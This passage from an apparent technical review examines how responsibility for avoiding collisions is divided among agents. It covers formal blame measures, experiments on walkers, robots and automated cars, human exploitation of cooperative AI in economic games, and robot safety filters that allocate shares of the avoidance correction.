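where $J(\pi)$ is the total reward the agents can expect from their actual policies, with later rewards counting for less, and $J(\pi^*)$ is what they could expect from the best joint policy.

They compare several ways of dividing this loss. An agent's marginal contribution is what the group would have gained if that agent alone had switched to its best policy. The Shapley value works as it does for FeAR, except that agents join the group by switching to their best policies. "Max-efficient rationality" assigns as much blame as possible without giving any agent or group more than it could have gained by changing its own behaviour.

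The van example shows how these methods differ. Suppose that a crash costs 100, and that nothing else matters.

| Measure | Either car alone blocks the van | Only both cars together block it |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility | ½ each | 1 each |
| Marginal contribution | 0 each | 100 each |
| Shapley value | 50 each | 50 each |
| Max-efficient rationality | 0 each | 100 in total, split in any way |

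If neither driver could have prevented the crash alone, the marginal contribution assigns no blame to either. If either driver could have, it assigns each of them the full loss, for a total of twice the loss. The Shapley value always divides exactly the full loss, but it gives the same answer in both cases, so it doesn't show whether one driver could have prevented the crash alone.

The Banzhaf index is similar to the Shapley value but gives every possible group of other agents the same weight, so the blame it assigns can add up to more than the cost of the crash. Suppose three cars crash at a cost of 100, and any two of them could have prevented it by giving way. The Banzhaf index assigns 50 to each, or 150 in total.

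The Shapley value has a different problem. It can assign an agent more blame for doing better. Suppose two drivers would gain 100 if the first left a gap and the second merged into it, but the second refuses to merge. Leaving the gap then gains nothing, while closing it gains 10. The first driver's blame is the average of what that driver could have gained by acting differently and what the pair would still lose if only the second driver did their best. This comes to 5 for leaving the gap and 45 for closing it. That may be fair if we want people to keep offering to cooperate, but it discourages them from making the best of a bad situation. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a new method that avoids this problem but leaves some of the loss unassigned.

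They also require that nobody receive extra blame because an investigator is uncertain about how people behaved. They call this Blackstone consistency, after the jurist who thought it better to let ten guilty people escape than to punish one innocent person. If the evidence suggests a driver deserves anywhere from 20 to 50 units of blame, the driver should get no more than 20. In their simulations, methods that assigned more total blame were typically less robust to this uncertainty.

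This approach is hard to apply to a particular crash for two reasons. It assigns blame for the expected results of a policy, so a driver who habitually looks at a phone is to blame even on days when nothing happens. It also assumes that every agent sees the complete state. A driver who pulls out from behind a parked lorry can't see everything, and it would be unfair to compare them with someone who could.

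In a 2022 paper, Triantafyllou's team studied actual causes in decisions where each agent sees only part of the situation. Mu and Najib's method, which divides the avoidable probability of a harm among the agents, also allows for chance. George and colleagues point out that causal methods of this kind assume the model captures how the situation works. After a crash, the model must therefore capture how one driver would have reacted if the other had acted differently, which no recording shows.

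## How people give way and whom they blame

Researchers can test these ideas on people by recording how they move around each other or by asking them whom they blame when something goes wrong. The two methods often produce different results for the same encounter.

### Two walkers on crossing paths

When two people cross paths on foot, the one who passes second does slightly more to avoid a collision. Olivier, Marin and colleagues (2013), in *Collision avoidance between two walkers*, asked 30 volunteers to walk in pairs across a 15-metre square, each from one corner to the opposite one. Walls hid the two from each other until they had reached a comfortable speed and were about 6 metres from the centre. This largely solves the problem of the hidden desired control, because neither walker could have adjusted to the other before that moment.

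The researchers tracked the minimal predicted distance, which is how close the two would come if both kept their current speed and direction. For paths that cross at right angles, it is

$$m = \frac{|b u - a v|}{\sqrt{u^2 + v^2}},$$

where the first walker is $a$ metres from the crossing point and moving at speed $u$, and the second is $b$ metres from it and moving at speed $v$. Suppose both walk at 1.5 metres per second, and they are 4.5 and 5 metres from the crossing point. Their centres would pass 0.35 metres apart, so they would bump into each other. If the second walker slows to 1.3 metres per second, the distance rises to 0.83 metres.

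Olivier's team calculated each walker's contribution by multiplying each small change in the walker's speed or direction by its effect on the predicted distance, then adding up the results. A responsibility share is also a deviation multiplied by its effect, but Olivier's team measured each deviation from the walker's own velocity a moment earlier.

*Minimal predicted distance*, an earlier experiment with 30 walkers, found that people adjust only when the predicted distance is below a metre. Olivier's team therefore analysed the 260 crossings that started below that. On average, the predicted distance rose from 0.38 to 0.86 metres, mostly between 3 and 1.6 seconds before the walkers passed each other. The second walker contributed 56.8 per cent of the increase and the first 43.2 per cent. The second walker mainly slowed down at first and turned later, while the first mainly turned. The crossing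 order almost never changed.

This is close to the half-and-half rule that robotics started from. If an adjustment by either walker has the same effect, a safety filter would reproduce the split with deviation weights of about 0.57 for the first walker and 0.43 for the second. But the percentages divide up the correction the walkers actually made, so they always add up to 100 and can't show whether a pair left more room than necessary. They are also averages, which could hide much variation between pairs.

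*How do walkers avoid a mobile robot crossing their way?* (Vassallo, Olivier and colleagues, 2017) reviews other walking experiments and reports that observers can predict with 95 per cent confidence who will pass first when the walkers are still 2.5 metres from crossing. The experiments also suggest that walkers' adjustments depend more on the situation than on their personal characteristics. At least for pedestrians in a laboratory, this supports models such as the 2024 network of Remy's team, which gives the same weights to any two people in the same state.

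Larger groups are harder to model. In *Collision Avoidance With Multiple Walkers*, Meerhoff, Pettré and colleagues (2018) had one person cross the path of two others, and found that people sometimes deal with the other walkers one at a time and sometimes with both at once. A filter that constrains only the least safe pair suits one-at-a-time encounters, while a filter that constrains every pair suits encounters where people deal with both walkers at once.

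### When the other walker is a robot

In the 2017 experiment, Vassallo and colleagues replaced one of the walkers with a wheeled robot 1.42 metres tall. It drove in a straight line at 1.4 metres per second and never reacted to anyone, so the person had to make any adjustment needed to avoid a collision. Seven people took part, and the analysis covers 243 crossings.

In 29 per cent of the crossings, a person who was on course to pass first gave up the lead and went behind the robot. Nobody did the reverse. Giving up the lead took a larger adjustment than extending it would have. The typical person who gave way started out 0.29 metres ahead and passed 0.58 metres behind, a change of almost 0.9 metres. Extending the lead to 0.81 metres, about the distance two people leave, would have taken a change of only about 0.5 metres.

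In *How do walkers behave when crossing the way of a mobile robot*, Vassallo, Olivier and colleagues (2018) then programmed the robot to follow human rules. The robot steered to pass behind the person if the person was ahead, and in front if the robot was ahead. Across 279 crossings with ten new participants, people gave up the lead only 8 per cent of the time.

The contrast is even larger among crossings where the person started slightly ahead. In 2017, people who started less than a metre ahead gave up the lead in 70 of 111 crossings (63 per cent). In 2018, when all leads were below about 0.9 metres, they did so in 22 of 166 (13 per cent).

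It is less clear why people changed. In 2017, the researchers told participants that an obstacle might interfere with them. In 2018, they said that a robot might obstruct them and could adapt its path to theirs. People may have kept the lead because of what the researchers told them rather than how the robot moved. This is more plausible given that the robot began its manoeuvre 2 metres before the crossing point, about 1.4 seconds away at walking speed. Two human walkers have usually finished most of their adjustments by then. An experiment could separate the two explanations by telling half of the participants that the robot adapts, and making it adapt for half of each group.

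How people behave also depends on the kind of machine. In *From HRI to CRI*, 28 people walked through a gate alongside either a robotic wheelchair or the humanoid robot Pepper. They were more cautious and more likely to follow social rules around the wheelchair, perhaps because people associate a wheelchair with a person who needs room.

All of these studies used physical robots and real walking, so they are strong evidence about movement. However, the samples are small, and the same few people made all the crossings. Seven volunteers in a gymnasium can't show how often a city's pedestrians would step aside for a delivery robot.

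### Taking advantage of a cooperative machine

People gave way to the unresponsive robot more than they needed to, but they can do the opposite when they expect a machine to cooperate. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) ran nine online experiments in which each participant played games for small sums of money against either an anonymous person or an AI. The games did not involve moving through physical space.

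The game closest to traffic is Chicken. If both players give way, each gets 70 points. If only one gives way, that player gets 20 and the other gets 100. If neither does, both get nothing. A player who cares only about points should push on if the other is more than 40 per cent likely to give way. When playing another person, 69 per cent of people gave way, which earned them on average about 15 points (30 cents) less than pushing on would have.

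In the Trust game, the second player decides after learning that the first has cooperated. The second player can take 100 points and leave the first with nothing, or let each player have 70. The situation resembles meeting a car that has already stopped for you.

| Game | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (second player) | 75% | 34% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
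| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Reciprocity (last decision) | 43% | 22% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% |

Players expected as much cooperation from the AI as from a person, so distrust does not seem to explain why people cooperate less with an AI. In Chicken, 70 per cent expected the AI to give way and 67 per cent expected a person to. The Stag Hunt results are also evidence against the explanation that people simply want to beat the machine. In that game, a player who betrays a cooperative partner ends up ahead of the partner but earns less than by cooperating, and people cooperated with the AI about as often as with a person.

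The evidence is much stronger for Trust than for Chicken. Karpus and colleagues used one-sided tests, which are reasonable when a hypothesis predicts the direction of an effect, but with two-sided tests the results for Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma would be right at the usual 5 per cent threshold. The team then repeated Trust and Chicken with the AI described differently. People still exploited it in Trust, but in Chicken they cooperated more than before. The team attributes this partly to weaker exploitation and partly to greater general caution, perhaps because of the pandemic.

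Exploitation also varies between countries. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, ran Trust and the Prisoner's Dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared the results with those of the earlier American participants. In Trust, 66 per cent of Japanese second players cooperated with a person and 56 per cent with an AI. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 41 per cent cooperated with a person and 42 per cent with an AI.

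The evidence supports the conclusion that exploitation was weaker in Japan than in the United States, but the study's description of it as absent in Japan is a little too strong. Across both games combined, among players in Japan who knew or expected that their partner would cooperate, 69 per cent cooperated with a person and 61 per cent with an AI. That difference is not statistically significant, but the data are also compatible with a moderate effect.

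### When the car gives way for you

Assistance systems can also change how people treat each other. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) had 150 pairs of people drive small physical robot cars toward each other over the internet. The cars shared a single road, and leaving it cut a car's speed by 75 per cent. Each pair played ten rounds, and each player earned up to $1.50 a round for reaching the other end quickly.

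Exactly one driver gave way in 34.6 per cent of rounds when people drove manually and could not send messages. Automatic braking raised this to 48.6 per cent, apparently because the stop gave people time to think. Automatic steering, which swerved both cars off the road at the last moment, reduced it to 4.7 per cent. Drivers with manual control sometimes took turns giving way, especially when they could send short messages, but nobody with automatic steering alone did. In a separate set of pairs, the steering's harmful effect persisted after the researchers switched it off halfway through.

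These results matter for estimating responsibility from recordings of vehicles. When both cars swerve automatically, each makes part of the correction. Neither person chose to give way, but the recording makes both seem accommodating. Responsibility shares estimated from it would therefore be accurate for the cars but not for the people controlling them.

### Automated cars in traffic

If a car always gives way, pushing ahead is the best choice for everyone around it. In the Chicken game above, a player who knows the other will give way gets 100 points for pushing ahead and 70 for giving way. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) credits this argument to the planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball, who predicted that people would widely exploit automated cars. Later papers sometimes cite the prediction as though someone had observed it.

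Field studies give mixed evidence on whether drivers behave differently around automated cars. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) reviews a field test in which 18 drivers accepted smaller gaps in front of an automated car than in front of a human-driven one. But *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) describes a similar Dutch field experiment as a "Wizard of Oz" study, in which a hidden human drives a car that looks automated. Such a study measures what people believe about automated cars, not how they respond to a real one. A critic of that experiment argued that drivers' reactions depend on how much they trust the technology. Another field study found that drivers reacted differently only when they could see that a car was automated.

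Simulator studies also disagree. In *An investigation into human-autonomous vs. human-human vehicle interaction in time-critical situations* (2019), drivers under time pressure were more willing to merge in front of automated cars than human-driven ones. In *Investigating Differences in Behavior and Brain in Human-Human and Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interactions* (2022), Unni, Trende and colleagues used a similar set-up for left turns across oncoming traffic. They told 13 drivers that the automated cars were defensive and braked faster, although all the simulated cars drove the same way. The drivers earned a bonus for finishing each set of ten junctions on time. Their safety margins were not significantly smaller in front of automated cars than in front of human-driven ones, although the gaps they accepted in front of automated cars varied less in size.

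Unni's team could also predict from brain activity, with 67 per cent accuracy on average, which kind of car a driver was turning in front of. They interpret this as a difference in how drivers value their actions. However, every automated car was yellow and had no visible driver, so some of the difference in brain activity may come from how the cars looked.

A third simulator trial, part of the GATEway project reported by the British transport laboratory TRL, also found no significant difference between the gaps people accepted in front of automated and human-driven cars. But people pulled into smaller gaps when the traffic contained more automated cars. If that holds on real roads, comparing how drivers treat the two kinds of car would miss part of the effect, because people would also pull into smaller gaps in front of human-driven cars.

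Using recordings from public roads, several studies in these reviews find that people follow automated cars more closely than human-driven ones. The reviews contradict each other on whether the followers drive more steadily or more erratically. A driver can safely leave a little less room behind a car that brakes smoothly, so following closely isn't necessarily exploitation. Pulling out in front of a car because it will stop is a clearer case of exploitation, since it forces the other car to brake.

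Some people deliberately take advantage of automated cars. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It’s Not Just Her* quotes a driver who goes first at stop signs even without the right of way, because she knows the robotaxi will stop. One anecdote can't show how common this is, but the 2024 review mentions a study in which aggressive drivers were more likely to exploit automated cars. An average across all drivers could therefore look small even if a minority does it constantly.

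The way automated cars drive is changing too. Wilkins reports in *Waymo Has Been Reprogramming Its Robotaxis to Drive More Aggressively* that Waymo has made its cautious cars "confidently assertive". Any measurement of how people treat automated cars depends on how the cars behaved at the time and how long people take to notice a change.

### Blame when a person supervises a machine

None of these experiments examined who was at fault. The best-known study of that question is *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), by Awad, Levine and colleagues. They described hypothetical crashes in which two drivers, such as a person and a machine, shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one driver had made an error, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was the person or the machine. When both had made errors, participants blamed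 the machine less.

Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility doesn't predict this difference. If the person and the machine could each have prevented the death alone, both have a degree of 1. Participants must therefore have considered something else, such as what they think a person at the wheel ought to do, or whether a machine can be at fault in the way a person can.

In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, Beckers and colleagues (2022) studied whether people make allowances for how hard it is to take over from a partly automated car. Participants recognised that the automation had reduced the driver's ability to avoid the crash, but still mainly blamed the driver.

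An example shows how far this is from the formal measures. Suppose the automation fails, and a driver who tries to take over has only a 20 per cent chance of preventing the crash. If the automation had worked, there would have been no crash at all. Mu and Najib's method, which divides the avoidable probability of harm, gives the driver

$$\tfrac12(1 - 0.8) + \tfrac12(0 - 0) = 0.1,$$

and gives the automation the other 0.9. People who mainly blame the driver rank the two the other way round.

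The formula may still be right. It measures how much each party could have reduced the harm, while people may have been judging whether the driver did their duty. People may also have been wrong. Beckers's result is evidence against any theory that lets low ability excuse the driver, if the theory is meant to predict what juries will conclude. For a theory of what juries should conclude, the result may instead be a reason to instruct them better.

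In both studies, a person and a machine share control of one car. Responsibility models mostly describe encounters in which the person and the machine are in separate vehicles and the person isn't supervising anything. The results don't transfer directly to those encounters, because observers who expect a driver to monitor their own car's automation may not expect the same driver to compensate for someone else's robotaxi.

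In the 2021 games, people who exploited a kind AI in the Reciprocity game felt significantly less guilty than those who exploited a kind person. In the comparison between countries, players who exploited an AI rated their guilt on a scale from 0 to 6, averaging 2.5 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States. Guilt and behaviour differed in the same direction between the two countries, but Karpus and colleagues had no specific prediction about emotions before they collected the data. They also asked about feelings only after showing people the outcome, so the answers can't establish that expected guilt made anyone cooperate.

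### Speeding up to get out of the way

George and colleagues say that people tend to blame those who speed up, even though, by their measure, accelerating on a crossing path can give others more room. The two studies they cite on blame are about attitudes to speeding, one of them in Finland. The claim is plausible, but these studies don't test it, because disapproving of drivers who break the speed limit is different from blaming someone who briefly accelerates to clear a crossing.

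The formal result is easy to check with the two walkers. Both start at 1.5 metres per second and would pass 0.35 metres apart. The table gives the new predicted distance if one of them changes speed.

| Change | Predicted distance |
|---|---|
| First walker speeds up to 1.7 m/s | 0.77 m |
| First walker slows to 1.3 m/s | 0.13 m |
| Second walker speeds up to 1.7 m/s | 0.07 m |
| Second walker slows to 1.3 m/s | 0.83 m |

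Two walkers are already on course to bump into each other. If the one ahead speeds up, they avoid the collision, but if the one behind speeds up, they collide more directly. Someone who always blamed the faster walker would therefore be right only in the second case. Real walkers seem to understand the difference. Vassallo and colleagues programmed their second robot using a summary of human avoidance in which the person ahead speeds up slightly and turns away, while the person behind slows down.

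Models of responsibility shares can get this wrong too. The barrier function in the simple walker examples depends only on the distance between the two people, so a walker gets credit for moving directly away from the other. Someone still approaching a crossing point therefore gets credit for slowing down and turning away, even if they are ahead. If the first walker speeds up without turning, this model counts that as a negative contribution, while Olivier's measure counts it as positive. An analyst using the distance-based model would conclude that a helpful walker had made the situation worse.

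It is still reasonable to be suspicious of acceleration. The table assumes that the other walker carries on as before. If that walker also speeds up, both have less time to react and any collision is harder. The severity of a car crash rises steeply with speed, so for cars a general rule against speeding up near others may prevent more harm than it causes, even though it forbids some helpful actions. FeAR can't show whether it would, because it counts collision-free options and doesn't measure how bad a collision would be.

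A direct test would show observers pairs of animated crossings that end with the same passing distance. In one crossing of each pair, the first agent makes room by speeding up, and in the other, the second agent makes room by slowing down. If observers criticise the first agent more than the second, they object to speeding up itself. If they don't, their usual objection is probably to the danger that often comes with speeding up.

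### Matching the evidence to the claim

Recorded behaviour can test a model of shares if the experiment establishes what people wanted to do. Olivier's walls make the crossing data unusually good for this. A model fitted to some pairs of walkers should predict that other pairs will divide the correction roughly 57 to 43, and that the person ahead will mainly turn. The non-reactive robot is a harder test because the model has to predict when people will give up the lead and make a much larger correction than they needed to. The lane-swap recordings from the driving simulator are a weaker test because they come from fewer pairs of people and depend on a hand-written desired control.

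A model of blame can't be tested against behaviour, because a party that makes a large share of the correction may not have a duty to make it. If many drivers cut in front of robotaxis, recordings will show robotaxis making most of the corrections, but the drivers who cut in may still be at fault.

Researchers can use judgements to test whether a formula for blame matches what observers think, but people who make the same judgement can behave very differently. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), a study of merging in a simulator, some participants described the automated cars as aggressive or reckless. One of them let those cars go ahead. Another, who expected dangerous behaviour from cars of a certain colour, tried to overtake them and get clear. A model that learned shares of responsibility from ratings of aggressiveness would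 treat these two drivers alike, although only one gave way.

Causal claims need an experiment that changes what one agent does and measures how the other responds. Vassallo's comparison of two robots comes close, but the instructions also changed. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (2026) analyses an experiment better suited to cars. People drive up to a four-way junction while an automated car matches their speed so that both arrive together. The automated car is set to always yield, never yield, or imitate how human drivers decide. Because the researchers control this behaviour, they can attribute differences in how people drive to it. They could also test a model of blame on the same encounters by asking the drivers afterwards who was at fault.

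## Building an agent that takes its share

An engineer programming a robot has to choose a basis for deciding who deviates, while someone analysing recordings only has to work out who deviated. The engineer also needs a plan for when the other party does less than the program assumes. A company that runs every robot in a warehouse can choose any rule and make the shares add up, but nobody can assign a share to a pedestrian on a pavement.

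### Rules for fleets of robots

One way to choose the shares is to minimize the total squared deviation. For the two walkers who are 1.5 metres apart and both want to advance at 1 metre per second, a joint safety filter with equal weights does this by giving each walker half of the needed correction of 1.583 metres per second. Their squared deviations then add up to 1.25. If one walker made the whole correction, the total would be 2.51.

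*Combinatorial Safety-Critical Coordination of Multi-Agent Systems via Mixed-Integer Responsibility Allocation* describes a method with the same aim for large fleets, which assigns each pair's entire constraint to one robot. A central program calculates the squared deviation each robot would need to keep the pair apart by itself, assigns the constraint to the robot with the smaller value, and broadcasts the result. Each robot then runs a safety filter containing only its own constraints.

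For a single pair this is wasteful, as the figure of 2.51 shows. It helps in crowds, where uncoordinated robots often both react to the same conflict. In a simulation, 100 agents took 7.50 seconds to all reach their goals, compared with 22.60 seconds when each agent reacted to everyone. The simulation didn't limit acceleration, though, so it can't show whether real robots could have carried out their assignments.

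The central program may not be necessary. In the simplified problem it solves, the costs add up, and the only requirement is that at least one robot in each pair takes the constraint. The best assignment therefore gives the constraint to the robot with the lower cost in each pair, and the two robots could work this out by exchanging their costs. *Auction-Based Responsibility Allocation for Scalable Decentralized Safety Filters* (Autenrieb and Spiller, 2025) uses an auction that needs only messages between neighbours.

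A robot that takes on a whole constraint still has to estimate what its partner will do, and the safety proof holds only if the robot never underestimates how fast the partner approaches. Suppose the right walker has the whole constraint and the left walker advances at 1 metre per second. If the right walker predicts this correctly, it backs away at 0.583 metres per second. If it assumes that the left walker will stand still, it advances at 0.417 metres per second, and the two close at 1.417 metres per second, more than three times the limit.

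Lyu, Luo and Dolan (2023), in *Risk-aware Safe Control for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via Dynamic Responsibility Allocation*, use risk as the ground. The risk between two agents is high when they are close or closing fast, with an allowance for bad cases of random error in their movements. Each agent's total risk $R_i$ is the sum of its risks with everyone else. In any pair, agent $i$ then gets the fraction

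$$\omega_i = \frac{R_j}{R_i + R_j}$$

of the permitted decrease in the barrier function. The agent at greater risk gets less freedom and has to move more cautiously. Lyu and colleagues call $\omega_i$ a responsibility share, but a larger one lets an agent deviate less.

With only two agents, both face the same risk, so this rule splits the permitted decrease evenly. Any unevenness comes from third parties, and its size also depends on a constant that the formula adds to every pairwise risk to keep it positive. Suppose two agents in a group of six have total risks of 10 and 30 before the constant is added. A constant of 10 for each of their five neighbours raises the totals to 60 and 80, and the safer agent gets 57 per cent of the permitted decrease. A constant of 100 raises them to 510 and 530, and the safer agent gets 51 per cent.

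In 50 simulated merges from a slip road, Lyu and colleagues found that every pair of vehicles kept the required 5 metres apart. They also had six agents swap places, which took 402 seconds with their rule and 617 with a central filter that minimised total deviation at each moment. Minimising deviation at each moment therefore doesn't necessarily get agents to their goals sooner. Their rule improved on fixed equal shares by only 4.7 per cent, and it did so because the two agents in the middle stopped and let the others move around them. The test used one arrangement of six agents, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to others.

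### Ability and feasibility

*Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation* assigns more of the responsibility for safety to the robot that can more easily get back on course. Robot $i$'s share is $\sigma_i/(\sigma_i + \sigma_j)$, where $\sigma_i$ is the strongest acceleration it can produce toward its intended motion. When a robot with $\sigma = 3$ meets one with $\sigma = 1$, the first therefore takes 75 per cent of any braking the pair needs. If the second robot can supply only 10 per cent of the braking, the feasibility limits raise the first robot's share to 90 per cent.

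As with the rule based on personality scores, what this share means depends on the situation. When the pair has room to spare, the nimble robot gets 75 per cent of the freedom instead of 75 per cent of the work.

The test used up to 30 simulated robots of five kinds, including some that could only drive forward, in an area 11 metres square. With 30 robots, 89.6 per cent reached their goals. Robots had no permitted action 3.48 per cent of the time under an even split and 1.92 per cent under the rule. Most of the gain came from the forward-only robots, whose rate fell from 13.47 to 6.62 per cent. In a trial with five real robots, the more manoeuvrable ones made the larger avoidance movements.

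Setting each pair's split separately can still require a robot with several neighbours to accelerate in ways it can't combine. Suppose three robots are in a line, and the outer two are closing on the middle one too fast. Each neighbouring pair must accelerate apart at a combined 2 metres per second squared, and each robot can produce 3. Under an even split, the middle robot would have to accelerate at 1 away from each neighbour, which it can't do because they are on opposite sides. If each outer robot supplies the full 2, the middle one doesn't have to accelerate at all.

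Sah and Keshavan (2026) look for such solutions directly in *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters*. A central program uses all the constraints together to choose the shares that maximize the smallest slack among the robots. It broadcasts only the shares, and each robot then picks the permitted action closest to its desired one.

They simulated groups of 6 to 12 vehicles that could accelerate only in the direction they were facing. The table's figures are for fleets whose vehicles differed up to fourfold in strength.

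| Split | Steps at which a vehicle had no permitted action | Runs that broke the safety distance |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 51.0% | 118 of 160 |
| Weighted by ability | 49.2% | 121 of 160 |
| Optimised for feasibility | 6.2% | 24 of 160 |

Weighting by ability barely helped, which seems to contradict the earlier result. The type of vehicle may matter more than crowding. Ability is a useful guide when a nimble robot can take on some of a clumsy one's share, but all of Sah and Keshavan's vehicles had the same severe limit on their direction of thrust. Crowding can't be the whole explanation, because groups of six vehicles had about as much space each as the 30 robots in the other test, and the even split still failed at 28.9 per cent of steps. Sah and Keshavan's optimised split is better in these conditions, but 15 per cent of its runs were still unsafe, and it does nothing to prevent deadlock.

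Some of these rules would be hard to use around people because of the information they need.

| Ground for the split | Needs central coordination? | What the agents must know |
|---|---|---|
| Least total deviation (joint filter) | Yes, or full communication | Everyone's desired control |
| Cheapest robot takes the whole constraint | Yes as published, though messages between pairs could suffice | Each robot's cost and the other's likely action |
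| Risk (Lyu and colleagues) | No | Everyone's position and velocity, and the size of random errors |
| Manoeuvring ability | No | The neighbour's limits and intended velocity |
| Feasibility (Sah and Keshavan) | Yes | Everyone's state and limits |
| Human custom (Cosner and colleagues) | No | How people usually behave in similar scenes |

### Driving by human custom

Cosner and colleagues argue that a self-driving car can't rely on centrally chosen preferences, because nobody can assign preferences to the drivers around it. Their car instead uses constraint offsets learned from human driving. They tested it in 120 ten-second simulated scenarios, in traffic that imitated human drivers, and made the car's desired control deliberately pushy by adding extra acceleration. They compared the learned offsets with an even split of responsibility and with a filter that guarded against the worst the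 other drivers could do.

| | Worst case | Even split | Learned shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety violations | 0.833% | 2.50% | 0.833% |
| Time spent off the road | 1.48% | 0.59% | 0.54% |
| Distance score | 290 | 309 | 308 |

With the learned shares, the car covered 6 per cent more distance than with the worst-case filter and spent about a third as much time off the road. Its rate of violations was the same.

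The comparison with the even split is much less certain. The violation rates are all exact multiples of one in 120, so they are probably the fraction of scenarios with a violation. If so, the learned shares led to a violation in one run and the even split in three. If two equally safe filters had four violations between them, chance alone would divide the violations at least as unevenly as three to one five times out of eight. Reliably detecting a real difference of this size would take roughly 900 scenarios per filter.

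Even the worst-case filter had a violation. None of the three filters gave a strict guarantee, because each could break its constraint, at a penalty, when no permitted action existed.

A robot could also use the deviation weights that Remy and colleagues estimate. It would solve the joint filter for everyone, then carry out its own part of the solution. The other parts are only predictions of what people will do, and the robot cannot enforce them.

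### When the shares don't add up

Suppose the left walker is a robot and the right walker is a person. They are 1.5 metres apart, and each has a preferred forward speed of 1 metre per second. The robot's program assumes that people make 80 per cent of the correction, so the robot makes 20 per cent and slows to 0.683 metres per second. But this person thinks an equal split is fair, and slows to 0.208 metres per second.

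Together they have made only 70 per cent of the needed correction. They close at 0.892 metres per second, and since the barrier function falls by 3 per second for every metre per second of closing speed, it falls at

$$3 \times 0.892 = 2.675$$

per second. The permitted rate is 1.25. The safety proof for offsets gives no protection here, because the person never agreed to the condition that the robot's program assigned.

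Recalculating as they approach doesn't solve the problem if the percentages stay the same. The needed correction grows as the gap shrinks, but together they still make only 70 per cent of it. They reach the 1-metre limit after about 0.7 seconds, closing at 0.6 metres per second. In this model, they would stop only when they were 0.46 metres apart.

The opposite failure happens when the robot and the person are both too accommodating. If each makes 80 per cent of the correction, both back away at 0.267 metres per second. As the gap grows, the needed correction shrinks, and they stop exactly 2 metres apart. Each could now go forward if the other kept still or moved back, but both wait.

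If the robot had made 80 per cent of the adjustment and the person 20, the robot would have made room and the person would have kept moving forward. Waiting is safer than approaching too fast, but a robot that often gets stuck isn't much use, and it can block a doorway that other people need.

### Safeguards against a mismatch

The simplest safeguard is to stop relying on the other party when the plan isn't working. In the example, the robot only needs to stop moving, because the person is approaching at 0.208 metres per second, within the permitted closing speed of 0.417. If the robot had to allow for the person speeding up to 1 metre per second, it would need to back away at 0.583.

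But in the simulations of up to 30 robots, methods that always made such worst-case assumptions got fewer than 5 per cent of robots to their goals in groups of 20 or more. It seems better to use the worst case as a fallback. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) describes such a fallback for a single robot. A learned function predicts how safe the robot will be if it carries out its planned action. When the predicted safety is too low, the robot switches to a separate safe policy. The switching rule allows for errors in the predictions.

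A fallback only works if the robot can carry it out. If a person keeps walking towards a robot at 1 metre per second and the robot can reverse at only 0.5, no switching rule can keep them a metre apart on a line forever. Under the capability-aware method, a robot with no permitted action brakes as hard as possible. Sah and Keshavan's central program instead chooses actions for the whole group that minimise the worst shortfall. This left 4.3 per cent of steps without a permitted action, compared with 6.1 per cent when each robot relaxed its own constraints.

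The robot could also update its estimate of the person's share during the encounter, but it has to do so quickly. If it detects the mismatch after 0.2 seconds, it has to slow to 0.07 metres per second to meet the safety condition, whereas 0.208 metres per second would have been enough at the start. If it detects the mismatch after 0.3 seconds, it has to start backing away.

Updating can cause a new problem if the person updates too. Suppose each makes up whatever the other left undone a moment earlier. The robot goes from 20 to 50 per cent, and the person goes from 50 to 80, for a total of 130. Both then cut back to 20 and 50, and the cycle repeats. If each moves only halfway toward its new target, the robot goes to 35 per cent and the person to 65, which add up to 100. Van den Berg and colleagues' robots stopped swerving back and forth for much the same reason.

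Signalling could prevent the mismatch. The robot's movement is a signal if it comes early enough. Human walkers mostly adjust well before they pass each other, so a robot that slows down only at the last second gives people little information to act on. Explicit signals can help too, as when drivers in Shirado and colleagues' experiment used short messages to take turns.

However, a signal that the robot doesn't follow is worse than no signal. Suppose the robot signals that it will make 80 per cent of the correction, so the person makes only 20 per cent. If a third party then limits the robot to 20 per cent, the two close at 1.367 metres per second, which is 50 per cent faster than in the original mismatch. A robot should therefore signal only a share that it can still make if someone else gets in its way.

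### A margin for prediction errors

A robot can also add a margin for error to its safety condition. In the mismatch, the barrier function fell 1.425 per second faster than permitted. A margin of 1.425 would have made the robot slow by a further 0.475 metres per second, raising its share of the correction to the half that was missing. The drawback is that the robot also makes half of the correction when it meets a person who does make 80 per cent.

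Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control*, set the margin from past prediction errors. They simulate many encounters and compare the predicted left side of the safety condition with its true value. For each stage of an encounter, they find the smallest margin that keeps the average excess error below a chosen level. A small neural network then learns to predict the margin from the positions and speeds of the robot and the person and the distance between them. During an encounter, the margin is larger when people's behaviour is harder to predict.

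They tested this in five crowd scenes, with 100 runs of each.

| Method | Collisions | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| No margin | 38.8% | 96.4% |
| Fixed margin | 10.2% | 31.6% |
| Margin that adapts to the situation | 3.0% | 84.8% |

The adaptive margin is much better than the fixed one on both counts, and far safer than none. In one run, the robot slowed down and waited for a pedestrian, while the version without a margin cut across and collided. But the people were simulated by a model trained on recordings with no robots in them, and real people might take less care around a robot than the model predicts. The network also doesn't learn during the encounter, so it can't adjust to someone who is unusually stubborn.

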